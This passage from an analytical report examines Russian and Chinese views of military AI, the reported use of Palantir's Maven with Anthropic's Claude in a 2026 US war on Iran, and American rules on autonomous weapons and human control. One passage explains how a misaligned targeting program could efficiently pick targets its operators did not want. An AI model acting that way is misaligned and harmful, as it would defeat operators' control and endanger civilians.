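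The third reason Nadibaidze gives is technological sovereignty, the ability to do without technology that another country could withhold or misuse. Russian writers apply the idea to information as well as equipment, and want the state to control what circulates inside the country and keep hostile influence out. RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling* reports that Russian leaders also expect defence research to bring economic growth and replace technology that sanctions have cut off. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, predicted that AI could raise Russia's GDP by 1 per cent by 2025. Sberbank, one of Russia's main AI developers, stood to gain if the government accepted his prediction.

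These motives still depend partly on the United States. A country can be a great power only if other powers treat it as one, and Russian leaders care most about recognition from the strongest. Nadibaidze quotes the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin, who called combat robots "one of the symbols of the renaissance of armed forces" and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. Sovereignty also means independence from someone, and until recently that was mostly the West. But Russia's long border and shortage of soldiers would give it reasons to want unmanned systems even if the United States had no military AI.

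### Which account fits better?

Russia may want military AI mainly because it fears American superiority, or mainly because of its own needs and self-image. The timing of Russia's efforts, the content they borrow, the reasons Russia gives for them and other possible causes can help decide between these explanations, but they don't all support the same one.

The timing suggests that Russia's interest in automation in general had domestic causes. The Red Army tested remotely controlled tanks before the Second World War. Soviet work on early forms of AI began in 1962 in Zelenograd, a "science city" near Moscow, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy*. The timing of the national AI strategy, however, suggests foreign influence. Russia adopted it after the United States and China had adopted theirs, and Putin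 said it was no coincidence that so many developed countries had such plans.

The institutions and ideas that Russia borrowed from the United States are the best evidence of American influence. Examples include the Advanced Research Foundation and network-centric warfare, an American idea about linking forces through shared information that Russian theorists took up in the 2000s. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian writers still use American command networks as a baseline. But those writers also think in terms of the Soviet military's own automated command systems.

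Russian leaders speak of both countering NATO and protecting sovereignty, sometimes in the same year, so these statements do not settle which motive matters more. Each reason suits its audience, since a general asking for a new weapon will mention the enemy, and a president opening a technology conference will talk about the nation's future.

Russia would probably have wanted military AI without the American example, but it might have wanted different things. Its geography and shortage of soldiers are enough to explain unmanned vehicles and sensors along the border. Fear of the United States is a much better explanation for a Russian counterpart to DARPA, and for why officials examined an American strategy aimed at China for its effects on nuclear deterrence. Neither explanation helps much with the drones that Russia now buys in the greatest numbers, which it needs for the war in Ukraine.

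### Russian views in 2025 and 2026

The war in Ukraine has changed what some Russian theorists believe. Before 2022, many of them thought information, deception and psychological pressure were becoming more important than armed force. In 2025 the Russian author Trushin called the invasion a "watershed war" that contradicted earlier theory. The Finnish scholars Puranen and Kukkola, who cite him, think the war has turned Russian attention back to winning large conventional wars, at least for now. Many Russian writers say the war has demonstrated the revolutionary potential of AI. Puranen and Kukkola are more doubtful and describe AI's role in the war so far as mostly "emerging and imaginary".

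Unmanned forces now carry out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions, according to CSIS, and this has changed the software the military needs. Russian planners once wanted a single system to connect every level of command. Civilian engineers and volunteers have instead built tools that solve smaller problems, such as Glaz/Groza, which links drone operators directly to artillery crews and helps correct their fire. These tools do much of what Ogarkov's circle expected automation to do, but they run on cheap equipment and were often built without help from the large state institutes.

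Russia's leaders still have broad ambitions for military AI. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the arms programme for 2027 to 2036, which the Kremlin completed in late December 2025, provides for AI in nuclear forces, space systems, air defence, electronic warfare, command and unmanned vehicles. The list covers nearly all of the Russian armed forces, so it is a poor guide to priorities. The inclusion of nuclear forces is still significant, because Russia depends on them to make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

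The Kremlin considers military dependence on foreign AI unacceptable, but unavoidable in the short term. Some of the hardware is Western and is smuggled into Russia. China has become the other main source of technology. Russia began buying some components from China after the first Western sanctions in 2014, and its reliance on Chinese technology has grown a great deal since 2022. A policy meant to free Russia from the West has therefore made it more dependent on China. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that Chinese ideas about AI in war could spread to Russia along with the technology, although they expect Russian traditionalism and pride to hinder this.

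It is harder to establish what Russian officers now think of American AI. Puranen and Kukkola's systematic reading of Russian journals covers January 2014 to October 2024, so it predates the American models that alarmed Chinese officials in 2026. In that sample, fear of falling behind the United States shaped Russian thinking about AI, as it did Chinese thinking. Russian writers were worried by much weaker American systems, so they are unlikely to have become more relaxed, but this is an inference.

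### Why Russia expects less from AI than China does

Puranen and Kukkola compared Russian and Chinese texts from the same period. Writers in both countries thought AI would speed up command and strikes and help whoever adopted it first. The table shows where they differed.

| Subject | Russian writers | Chinese writers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's place in war | An important new tool, fitted into older theories | The basis of a new kind of warfare |
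| Command | AI supports commanders | People and AI combine in "hybrid intelligence" |
| Organization | Little discussion | Extensive changes to traditional units |
| Information warfare | AI strengthens existing methods | AI begins a revolution in "cognitive" warfare |
| Outlook | More threat than opportunity | A chance to leap into the lead |

Russian authors often try to quantify AI's effect. Some estimate that it could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. They still use the Soviet term "correlation of forces" for the overall balance between opponents, and the KGB built its computer model to measure that balance. Several expected fully autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years. Russian writers did not warn, as Hu Xiaofeng did, that a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up, nor did they share the Chinese hope of overtaking "on the curve".

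Resources probably explain much of this. China has the money, companies and factories to imagine taking the lead. Chatham House judges that Russia lacks the scientific base to catch up with advances elsewhere, and that the Kremlin doesn't want to try. Russia instead competes in chosen areas, often by asymmetric means. It therefore has good reason to look for cheap ways to undermine American advantages, such as jamming the signals that guide a weapon that costs far more than the jammer.

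Western analysts may make Russia's use of AI as an asymmetric response sound more deliberate than it is. Puranen and Kukkola note that Russian authors do not often describe AI this way explicitly. The idea appears indirectly, in claims that a small investment in AI could cancel out an opponent's military power. Russian military theory and practice have also differed before. Through the 2010s, theorists wrote about winning by manipulation and surprise while the armed forces kept planning for conventional wars and nuclear deterrence.

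Nuclear weapons are the other major difference. Russia inherited a huge arsenal from the Soviet Union, which lets it deter the United States without matching American technology. But this works only if enough missiles would survive an American attack and someone would be left to order their launch. Russian writers worry that AI could help the United States find its targets and make a disarming or decapitating strike possible. Soviet leaders had the same worry about the Pershing II. Russia relies on its nuclear weapons to offset American technology, so they are the weapons it most fears that technology could defeat, and no number of cheap drones would make up for losing them.

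## What China and Russia conclude from American AI in war

Foreign officers can learn more from a war than from a strategy paper, including whether a capability works on an enemy who is trying to defeat it, how often the attacker can repeat the performance, and how many missiles and aircraft it uses up. A sceptical general can also dismiss a rival's plans as propaganda more easily than he can dismiss a thousand bombed buildings.

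Kumar (2026) writes in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* that the 1991 Gulf War showed Beijing how obsolete its arsenal of copied Soviet weapons was. The Americans had destroyed an Iraqi army that used much the same kind of equipment. The PLA then made informatization the core of its modernization. Guided weapons were only a small fraction of what the Americans used in the war, so the PLA based its reforms on the most impressive part of the campaign. It may be doing the same with AI now.

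Kumar also attributes the PLA's turn towards joint operations and its new theatre commands of 2015–16 to the Iraq War of 2003. The commands came more than a decade after the invasion, so other causes could well have contributed.

### What AI did in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israeli missiles killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. By the White House's count, American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, including over 2,000 connected with command and 1,500 with air defence (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

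They chose many of these targets with the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system puts information from many sources on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition programs draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone images. An operator picks one, compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

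Maven also includes a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which lets analysts query the system in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Reports disagree about how much Claude mattered. The Washington Post, as summarized by The Decoder, wrote that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls Claude an add-on, because the parts of Maven that merge data and assess damage predate large language models, and argues that Claude does not recommend targets itself. Both accounts could be right if the Post meant Maven as a whole, not just Claude.

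In the first week of the war, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026). The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on the model's use, and was using it despite a recent government ban on the company. American forces also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but even less is public about its role there.

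In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. The official worked for an agency that helped run Maven, so these speed figures are not independent.

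The evidence from Iran is patchier. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, credited AI with getting threat warnings to pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported that Maven's users were at one point using about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes, a day. A heavy civilian user might use 250,000 a day, so the military was using about as many as 80,000 such users. Staff evidently liked the software, but the figure doesn't show whether they made better decisions with it. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked about Maven's performance in the war.

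### What the Americans already had

The daily totals suggest that much of the first day's success came from earlier preparation. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours. If that and the first-day figure are both right, the pace dropped to roughly 300 a day after the first day. It then stayed close to that level, since 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. The Americans had the same software throughout, but on the first day they also had a target list that planners had prepared in peacetime and an enemy who had not yet begun to move and hide.

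The attack on Iran also depended on weapons such as F-35 fighters, B-2 bombers, aircraft carriers and Tomahawk cruise missiles, most of them much older than Claude. In The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who teaches at Georgia Tech, argues that the United States can use AI in war only because of decades of investment and experience, and that some organizations squander advanced technology. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* likewise points out that the American military had been using algorithms in targeting for years, and says the new element was the scale and pace of the strikes.

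Speed could not make up for outdated information. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the Iranian base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, a change American intelligence apparently missed. A PLA officer who reads about Maven and buys something similar would therefore get only part of what the Americans used, perhaps the part that is easiest to buy.

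### What the PLA says it learned

According to Deepak (2026), in *China's military lessons and strategic posture in the Iran war*, the PLA gave its first public verdict on 3 March, the fourth day of the war. China Military Bugle, one of its social-media channels, posted five lessons totalling 27 words, and none of the lessons mentioned AI. The channel listed "Deadliest Threat: The Enemy Within" first. It also warned against blind faith in peace and the illusion of victory, acknowledged "superior firepower" and recommended self-reliance.

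Experts who spoke to The Cipher Brief took "the enemy within" to mean the informants who had helped Israel and the CIA penetrate Iran's leadership. Shen Dingli, an international-relations scholar in Shanghai, wondered whether the Americans, having found Khamenei so easily, also knew where all the Chinese leaders were. But the post appeared while Xi was purging senior officers, and Joseph DeTrani, a former CIA official, immediately thought of the purges. Beijing already had political reasons to warn officers about disloyalty before the war, so this lesson is poor evidence that the war changed anyone's mind.

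On 23 April a *PLA Daily* commentary called the Iran war a "turning point", Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. It claimed this was the first time a military had used AI throughout a cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessing strikes, and urged the PLA to move faster. According to Liu's full report, it also called for the PLA to develop "anti-AI" methods for disrupting an opponent's automated kill chains. The commentary therefore recommended both emulation and an asymmetric response.

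By August Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, had surveyed Chinese research on the war in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*. Several of the researchers belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. One of them, Xu Fangming, argued that the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to kill webs. In a kill chain each step depends on the one before, so an enemy can stop the attack by destroying the radar or cutting the link to the launcher. A kill web has several routes from sensors to weapons. If one radar fails, the network can take the target's position from a drone and pass it to a different launcher. AI has to find the new route quickly enough to be useful.

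Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology studied Maven. They described AI merging intelligence, ranking targets, planning routes and coordinating crewed and uncrewed aircraft throughout the kill web.

Kuang Lasheng, another researcher at the academy, focused more on preparation before the war. He argued that the American software was fast because it could draw on years of rehearsals, reports from human sources, technical collection and records of people's daily movements. Without this material, he warned, even powerful algorithms produce little of value. His argument connects the PLA's worry about AI with its worry about informants, since some of the data would have come from them. A government that accepts his argument has a military as well as a political reason to hunt spies.

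Kuang made much the same point as Lindsay, so at least some PLA researchers recognize that the achievement took more than software. This is awkward for the PLA because it can order software in months, but the data may take years to gather, and PLA authors have long complained of having too little.

### Cheap drones and costly interceptors

Chinese writers drew some of their lessons from Iran. The academy's Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei praised what they called "systems guerrilla warfare", in which the weaker side attacks the networks and supplies that advanced weapons depend on rather than the weapons themselves. They emphasized Iran's use of cheap drones to make its enemies fire expensive interceptors.

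If a drone costs $50,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $4 million, a defender who never misses still spends 80 times as much as the attacker, and may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. Kumar reports that American forces fired nearly 80 SM-3 interceptors in 12 days, roughly a year's production. He thinks that China, with a far larger industrial base than Iran's, could wear down an opponent this way much more severely.

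China would also have to defend itself against cheap drones. Authors linked to the PLA Air Force recommended supplementing advanced sensors and interceptors with inexpensive ones, and spreading the most important equipment across the defensive network. Chinese arms companies were already advertising systems that combined missiles, guns, lasers and jamming.

Other authors looked for new kinds of target. Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of China's National Defense University listed ports, warehouses, pipelines, power plants and data centres, whose loss would weaken an enemy's whole force. In May a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security drew attention to commercial data centres in particular. If a military relies on AI to find its targets, the buildings where the AI runs become worth bombing. Attacking them would be an asymmetric response to Maven that would not require China to build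 an equivalent system.

### How much of this was new?

Most of these ideas were in Chinese research before the war. The table compares them, using the work that Graham surveyed.

| Lesson | Before the war | What Iran added |
|---|---|---|
| AI should connect every step from sensor to weapon | Designs from the PLA's Rocket Force engineering university, combining drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals | An American system doing this in a large war |
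| Cheap weapons can exhaust good defences | A 2025 model of Israel's Iron Dome under increasingly dense rocket fire, and an article on earlier fighting with Iran | More evidence of how quickly the Americans use up interceptors |
| Command must survive the loss of some posts | Criticism of kill chains that break when one link fails | Attacks on real bases and command posts |
| Intelligence networks must exist before the war | Arguments by theorists at the Academy of Military Science | Kuang's account of why American targeting was fast |

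The PLA's purchasing records support the first row. Probasco and colleagues found that in 2023 and 2024 the PLA was asking for AI to help with command and targeting, well before anyone could have learned from Maven's use in Iran. The attention to commercial data centres may be newer, though it extends an old Chinese interest in attacking the networks that American weapons rely on.

Chinese officers learned from the Gulf War in 1991 that they had been preparing for the wrong kind of war, but in 2026 their researchers mostly concluded that they had been right. That conclusion can still change policy, because an officer who wants money for a kill web can now point to a war instead of a simulation, and his opponents will find it harder to argue that the technology is unproven.

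But researchers who look to a war for support for their theories will usually find some. The Iranian defences were also a fairly easy test, because American aircraft had essentially neutralized them within 100 hours. After that, Maven was choosing targets for pilots Iran had trouble shooting at. A Chinese or American commander in a war over Taiwan could expect much more jamming, deception and attack on his own network. Graham cautions that nothing he read proves the PLA has turned these lessons into doctrine or purchases.

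### Strikes without victory

Many Chinese writers also noticed that the United States had not won. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, wrote in June that "military strikes cannot fix political problems". In *8 takeaways from the US-Iran war* (Zhou, 2026), he wrote that the war had cost billions of dollars, depleted stockpiles and strained alliances, "all for very little gain". Iran still insisted on its right to enrich uranium, so the nuclear dispute was back where it had started.

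Zhou thought the war was effectively over, but within a month the ceasefire had collapsed, which somewhat strengthened his argument. RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, judged the opening strikes a success. They thought the campaign became less effective as Iranian resistance hardened and Iran moved to close the Strait of Hormuz.

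In November the war was still going on. Iran, led by Khamenei's son, was attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that still used the strait. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that by July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Cooper believes the military achieved its objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. Even if he is right, achieving them did not enable the United States to end the war.

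The Americans made decisions much faster than the Iranians, but nine months later they had not won. This should trouble anyone who assumes that the side with faster decisions wins, yet the PLA authors in Graham's survey hardly discussed it. They wrote about how to find, strike and survive. It was mainly Zhou and the foreign-policy researchers who asked what the strikes had achieved. Each group could be right about its own subject without anyone in Beijing having to reconcile their conclusions.

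A PLA planner could also answer that faster targeting failed in Iran because Washington expected too much of it, since the bombing was supposed to change how a large country behaved. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA's first task would be to keep American ships and aircraft away, and faster targeting would help with that. Taking and governing the island would be a political problem of the kind Zhou described, and Maven's record in Iran gives the PLA little reason to expect faster targeting to help there.

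### Did China become more afraid?

Opinion seems to have shifted during the war in Iran. In early March, barely two months after Maduro's capture, experts who spoke to The Cipher Brief thought Beijing had been surprised by the ferocity of the attack and by its timing in the middle of negotiations. Shen called the United States "a real tiger", contradicting the Chinese officials who had called it a paper tiger. By late July Yang Zi, a China specialist at RSIS, thought the raid on Venezuela had improved the American military's reputation but the war in Iran had damaged it. He expected China to take a harder line on security and thought the war had strengthened its hawks.

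These judgements concern different kinds of power. Chinese observers had good reason to fear an American first strike more than before, because they had just seen two succeed, but less reason to fear a long war with a country running short of interceptors. According to Kumar, more than 85 per cent of American fighters were available at the start of the war, but the share fell sharply after the second week as crews tired and mechanics took parts from one aircraft to repair another. A planner who believes both judgements would protect leaders and command posts against the opening strikes and build enough cheap weapons to outlast the Americans afterwards, which is much what Tian and Wang recommended.

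Either mood would give China a reason to spend more on military AI, so higher Chinese spending after the war would not show which mood prevailed. Published opinion is not a reliable guide either, since party outlets have an incentive to describe a rival as in decline.

Less fear does not necessarily make a war more likely. Wikistrat (2026), a consultancy, surveyed ten specialists on China and the PLA in early April, and almost all said the war had not made a Chinese move on Taiwan more likely. Ten foreign experts are a small sample, and they answered before the ceasefire and its collapse. Fulcrum lists reasons for restraint, including the PLA's reorganization, China's economic exposure and the risk of nuclear escalation. It also notes that American intelligence would see China mobilizing.

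Chinese observers also learned from the war that a private Chinese firm could use AI to follow an American build-up from thousands of kilometres away. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, used AI to sort Western and Chinese data and catalogue activity at American bases in the Middle East. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that images attributed to the company showed two carrier groups on their way before the war began. MizarVision is not part of the PLA but holds the certificate that military suppliers need.

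### Russia under American software

Russian forces have faced American military software directly since their full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Jamestown Foundation cites a January 2025 article in the Russian newspaper *Vzglyad*, which said Maven and Palantir had helped Ukraine collect, decode and translate Russian radio traffic. The Ukrainians reportedly used the results mainly to choose targets. In *Vzglyad*'s view, Washington was also using the war to test its military AI against Russian troops.

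The suspicion has some basis. In January 2026 Ukraine announced a "Dataroom", built with Palantir, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and check their algorithms on battlefield data (Gosselin-Malo 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). But the arrangement is at least as useful to Ukraine as to the Americans. Ukraine also has its own battlefield network, Delta, which The Insider's *General AI* (2026) treats as a third pillar of Ukrainian military AI, alongside Palantir and the drones of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Russian commentators who credit American software for Ukraine's success may be overlooking what the Ukrainians built themselves, perhaps partly because it is less embarrassing to struggle against a superpower than against a smaller neighbour.

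According to the Jamestown Foundation, the experience pushed Russia to develop its own AI. In August 2022, six months after the invasion, the defence ministry announced a department for AI in weapons. A year later it said that more than 500 AI projects were under way and that it would finish 222 of them by the end of 2023. AI was the main topic of its 2023 arms forum. The timing is consistent with American influence, but the ministry had been investing in military AI for years, and a war that was going badly would have been reason enough to look for better technology. The project figures come from the ministry and don't include how many of the 222 reached the troops.

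Vladimir Prikhvatilov, a senior fellow at Russia's Academy of Military Science, said in January 2024 that "for now we have virtually no chances to catch up" with China or the United States, because Russia's technology was inferior. The Jamestown Foundation, which quotes him, suggests that data from the war in Ukraine could narrow the gap. It might, but Ukraine is collecting data from the same battles and has Palantir to help process it.

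Russian interest in Maven grew after Iran. In July 2026 Russian state media relayed a London newspaper's report that NATO would use the system to watch for Russian troop movements near Russia's western border (RT, *Times*, 2026). In August the military analyst Dmitry Kornev called Ukraine one of the testing grounds for Palantir's new software (BFM.ru, *Украина стала одним из полигонов для обкатки системы Maven*).

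Yuri Knutov, who directs a museum of air-defence forces, gave the fullest Russian description of Maven in an interview with the state broadcaster RT (Полетаева, 2026, *Военный аналитик Кнутов*). He said that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had agreed with President Volodymyr Zelensky to place the system in Ukraine, after its use in Venezuela and Iran, to bring Ukraine's old Soviet weapons up to modern Western standards. According to Knutov, Maven finds Russian troops from their phone signals and from satellite and aerial images, then picks a suitable weapon. He also claimed that the order to fire usually goes out without approval from any headquarters. He offered no evidence for this claim, which would suit Russian propaganda.

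Knutov said that because a single data centre would be an obvious target, the Ukrainians were putting servers, cooling and communications into shipping containers, each covering one stretch of the front. If Russia destroyed one, the neighbouring containers could take over. The Ministry of State Security's think tank had identified the same weakness a few months earlier, from the opposite perspective.

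In October the news site Lenta.ru asked Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, whether Russia would build its own Maven. He thought it very likely that Russia was at least working on one, if it had not already built it, and described this as part of a worldwide trend. He gave no details, saying that the field was sensitive and public information was limited (*Возможность создания российского аналога систем Palantir оценили*, 2026). The Russian tools that outsiders know about, such as the artillery software Glaz/Groza, are far more modest.

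## Whether rivals follow American rules on speed and human control

Rivals learn what American forces have already done with AI by studying American wars. They can also learn what those forces may do next from American rules, which set how much testing a new system needs and which decisions a person must still make. In 2026 Washington began rewriting its rules in favour of speed, so it matters whether China and Russia will follow.

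The argument that rivals will follow American rules is that when Washington changes one, they take the change as evidence of what is feasible and what they would face in a war. Officers and companies that already want more automation then cite the change at home, and plans and purchases shift. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue more broadly, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, that America's lead in AI lets it influence "global standards, expectations, and operational conventions". Such influence is more plausible over allies, whose equipment has to work with American equipment, than over rivals.

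### What must hold at each step

Before rivals follow a new American rule, they must learn of it and believe that it will change what American forces do. They can usually learn of it easily because the Pentagon publishes so much, but it is harder to believe that the rule will change anything, since units may ignore it or it may only record what they were already doing.

Rivals must then infer how well American AI works from a rule about what people may let it do. A general may allow software to choose targets because it succeeded in tests, or because of orders to hurry. A rival that treats the permission as proof that the software works will overrate American AI. The rule is better evidence of which weapons the rival would face, because it would have to defend against even a bad autonomous weapon.

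Advocates of automation need a receptive superior, and the American example must help them more than it helps their opponents. A cautious Chinese officer could cite that example as proof that the Americans have become reckless, much as some PLA authors have cited the hacking of American drones.

Finally, planners need money and working technology, and they must buy something they would not have bought anyway. The PLA was already asking for AI to help with targeting in 2023 and 2024, so more such requests after an American rule change would prove little.

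The argument requires all four steps to hold. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous ones had, all four would hold only about 24 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a series of plausible steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. But Washington changes its rules often, and the argument needs all four steps to hold for only some of those changes. Most of the steps probably held for the Third Offset Strategy, which helped interest PLA writers in AI.

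### A directive that bans nothing

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The last published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it.

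The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a machine's proposed action before it happens. A commander who sends a drone into an area containing only enemy vehicles and lets it pick one may well be exercising enough judgment to comply. The phrase "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined. Noah Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous weapons" is disputed.

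Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Pentagon, that the directive bans certain weapons. It bans none and only determines which ones need extra review. The 2023 revision did not change this, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. If American officials have misread the directive as a ban, foreign officers may have done so too, and those who did would take a shorter review to mean that a ban had ended.

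Washington has also tried to spread its rules deliberately. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it pledge to test military AI rigorously, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

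The first version of the declaration also called on states to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped this provision from the revised text in November 2023. But at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This was a real restraint that both governments stated publicly, but it was easy to accept because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. They did not agree on a way to check compliance. Their statement also covered only the decision itself, not the software that might warn of an attack or advise a president how to respond.

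### "Speed Wins"

The Pentagon's current AI strategy is a six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. The copy issued by the Department of War (2026) is dated 9 January 2026. The public launch came on 12 January, when Hegseth gave a speech on the subject, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers and users intend. Misalignment differs from the unreliability of a missile that misses its target. A misaligned program might efficiently find targets its operators did not want, and making it faster would worsen the problem.

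Hegseth turned the principle into orders. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute, and told officials to review the funding of exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. One of seven priority projects was to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. He called the competition a race, and at one point an "AI arms race".

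The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09. But the directive is department policy, not law, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it.

Hegseth's wording has spread within the American military, at least. The US Navy's own strategy repeats his comparison between slowness and imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Daily users of GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about half of its three million personnel. Much of this use is office work, so the growth shows that the department can adopt software quickly but is little evidence about weapons.

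On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year. Until then the directive had no fixed schedule for revision, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The government had still not published a new version by late September, according to Tan Jingjing's Xinhua report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026).

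Congress may put some of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that the system keep records of how it selected targets, and that no AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. If the bill passed, Hegseth's board could not waive these requirements.

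The same Senate draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so senators were not trying to stop them. The testing office that would have to check the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Hegseth's memorandum, the 2023 directive and the Senate draft favour speed to very different degrees, so a rival that wanted to follow the American rules would have to decide which ones. An advocate in Beijing can choose whichever supports their own case.

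### Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause prevents a company from forbidding uses that the law allows. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. American forces nevertheless used Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran.

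The Pentagon has a serious argument that a supplier that can switch off a system, or refuse permission in the middle of a war, is a weakness an enemy might exploit. It can also point out that voters did not elect Anthropic. In NSPM-11 Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company could disable or degrade military AI without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against his policy, subject to waivers. But the company that built a model may know better than its customer where the model fails, and a lawful use can still be a bad idea.

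Foreign officers could draw opposite conclusions from this dispute. They could decide to prepare for fully autonomous weapons that use commercial models, because the Pentagon evidently wanted to keep that option. Or they could doubt that the technology is ready, because the maker of one of the best models did not want it used that way. Officers who read American rules only for threats will notice the Pentagon's demand and overlook the company's reluctance.

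### How the news travels

In April 2026 the Pentagon also quietly approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets, which Bloomberg described in June after seeing internal documents (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). On 26 June the Russian state agency Sputnik relayed the news in Chinese. It told readers that people initiate action under the current rules. The new doctrine allowed for a possible move to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. It also suggested that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI might require fully autonomous systems.

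Some of these details changed in news coverage. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) wrongly described Maven as a flight-control platform. On the same day, Полетаева reported the story for the Russian news site Life.ru under a headline that said the Pentagon would entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars, although the doctrine had mentioned this only as a possibility.

Rivals hear about American rule changes quickly, even ones the Pentagon has not announced. But the two news items were short and based on a Western report, and neither shows that a Russian or Chinese planner changed anything. The *PLA Daily* commentary that urged the PLA in April to move faster gave the war in Iran as its reason. Any effect of Hegseth's memorandum on Chinese writing will be hard to separate from the effect of the war, which began seven weeks later.

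### Counting commanders in *PLA Daily*

In NSPM-11, Trump accused unnamed competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, has promised the opposite for years. Jaehwan Lim, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, counted these promises in a collection of more than 145,000 of the paper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of the articles dealt with AI, command or party control.

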